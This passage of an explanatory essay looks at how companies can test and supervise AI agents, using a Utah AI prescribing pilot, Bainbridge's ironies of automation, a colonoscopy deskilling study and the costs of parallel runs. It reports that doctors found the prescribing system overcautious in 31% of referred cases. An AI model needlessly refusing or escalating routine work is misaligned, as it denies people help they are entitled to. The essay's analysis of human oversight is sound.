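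Doctors thought the system was overcautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could tune it to approve more. That might help patients, but the renewals doctors reviewed before the change would then be weaker evidence about how the system performs after it. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* cites Michelle Mello of Stanford University, who warns that vendors may change a tool significantly after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. For the same reason, a company that switches its agent to a new model should repeat at least some of its tests.

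The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. It objected that nobody had consulted it and that patients who get refills without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused because doctors were still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). By October, the state's experiment also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

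### Keeping a person to check the agent

A company can keep someone to review the agent's work instead of removing people completely. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explains why this is difficult. The paper is mainly about operators in process plants, such as chemical works, who watch automatic controls and take over if something goes wrong.

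Bainbridge's argument begins with earlier experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Making them write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to detect rare faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

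Operators who only watch get little practice, so a former expert may be a beginner again by the time the controls fail. They also lose track of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone called in suddenly has to act without that knowledge. An emergency is likely to need unusual actions, so the person taking over should be more skilled than average. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations couldn't be expected to have.

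Friedrichsen, in *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies this to people who supervise AI agents. He argues that their loss of skill isn't yet visible because most of them did the work themselves until recently. His piece is a commentary with no new data, but the laundry company's clerk would fit his description. She would still know the usual price of a pump service in her first month of reviewing, but she might not after three years, and she would have had fewer reasons to talk to the engineers.

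Research on searching for rare targets supports Bainbridge's point about attention. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of them. It also describes seven attempts to reduce these misses, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but this also increased false alarms.

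These experiments used pictures, whereas a reviewer can check an invoice line by line. But if the agent makes one serious mistake in 2,000 invoices and the clerk spends two minutes on each invoice, she will read for about 67 hours between serious mistakes. She would probably do better reviewing only the invoices the agent flagged as doubtful.

Planting mistakes in the agent's decisions might keep the clerk alert, as the inserted images are meant to keep airport screeners alert. But Bainbridge advised against artificially raising the rate of computer failure, because operators would stop trusting the system. The company could reduce this risk by telling the clerk right after each planted mistake that it was a test.

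### Do people lose their skill?

The best-known recent evidence on loss of skill comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who examine the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. The software was on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after the doctors had got used to the software.

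Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In about three months afterwards, the figure for examinations they did without its help was 145 of 648 (22.4%). The true fall could have been anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. When the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower.

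Budzyń and colleagues didn't assign doctors at random to use AI or not, and they acknowledge that other differences between the periods could have affected the result. The doctors did 795 examinations before the change and 1,382 afterwards, counting those with AI, so they may simply have been busier or more tired. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but this could have been chance. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed.

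Three months also seems a short time for doctors averaging 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive on days without the software, which would be easier to reverse. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American (*Is AI ruining our skills?*) that more studies were needed to confirm the effect.

Even if the whole fall was real, patients may have been better off overall. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If the software adds 8.1 points when it is on and costs 6 when it is off, it does more good than harm as long as it is on for at least 43% of examinations:

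6.0 / (6.0 + 8.1) ≈ 43%

In the Polish centres, the software was on for 53% of the later examinations. The calculation is rough because its figure for the gain comes from other hospitals. It also assumes that the software works whenever it is on, whereas a reviewer is there for the cases where the agent is wrong.

Scientific American describes accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When their employer took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Newcomers may never learn such tasks. In an Anthropic experiment with 52 software engineers, those prompted to use an AI assistant for a coding task scored an average of 50% on a quiz about it, compared with 67% for the others. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer needs most.

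Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. The laundry company could similarly give the clerk a random tenth of the invoices to handle from start to finish, without seeing the agent's decisions. She would stay in practice on 1,000 invoices a year and keep talking to contractors. If the agent also processed those invoices, without its decisions taking effect, the company would have a small, permanent parallel run.

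### What the tests cost

During a parallel run, a company pays for both the agent and the people. The laundry company's clerk has a salary of £28,000, so running the agent beside her for 6,000 invoices would cost about £16,800 in wages, plus the cost of having someone trace the disagreements.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the mistakes would cost. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent has a fault that strikes once in 2,000 invoices, and that without the trial the company would take a year to discover it. At £500 a time, five such mistakes would cost £2,500, far less than the trial. At £20,000 a time they would cost £100,000. The trial has a 95% chance of including at least one, so if somebody recognises it, the trial is worth about £19,000 on average:

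0.20 × 0.95 × £100,000 = £19,000

The trial is no longer worth its price if the agent would catch £1,000 of duplicate bills a month that the clerk misses, because waiting seven months then costs another £7,000. The company could avoid most of this loss by showing the clerk the agent's suspected duplicates during the trial, but it would then learn less about how many she catches by herself.

In medicine, a silent trial can harm patients by delaying the use of a tool that works. If AI raises the detection rate by 8.1 points, a centre that kept the software's marks hidden for 1,000 examinations would miss adenomas in about 81 more patients. A long silent trial is hard to justify for a tool that has already done well in 20 randomised trials, though a short one could check that it works with the centre's equipment. For newer tools, *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials partly because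 randomised trials are expensive.

Planted faults are usually the cheapest test, because they need a few days' preparation rather than months of duplicate staffing. A company should nearly always start with them, since an agent that fails on familiar errors isn't ready for a longer trial. A parallel run is worth paying for when mistakes are expensive or hard to undo and staff rely on information that nobody has written down. If several hundred invoices in a row reveal no new cause of disagreement, continuing the run mainly helps to find rare mistakes. The company can then compare the likely cost of those mistakes with another month's wages.

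Staged withdrawal costs less, because the agent does useful work from the start and the clerk's hours fall during the trial. It suits supplier payments, which the company can often recover. It is much riskier if the first mistake could kill someone, or if mistakes take years to appear, as with Ford's recalls. In such work, people should keep checking decisions before they take effect until other tests give good reason to stop.

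A permanent reviewer is worth the salary if the agent's mistakes are common enough to hold the reviewer's attention, or so costly that catching even a few would cover the salary. But Bainbridge pointed out that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get little practice. If the laundry company won't pay for the clerk to keep in practice, the money would be better spent on automatic limits, such as a rule that stops any payment more than 50% above the supplier's usual price.
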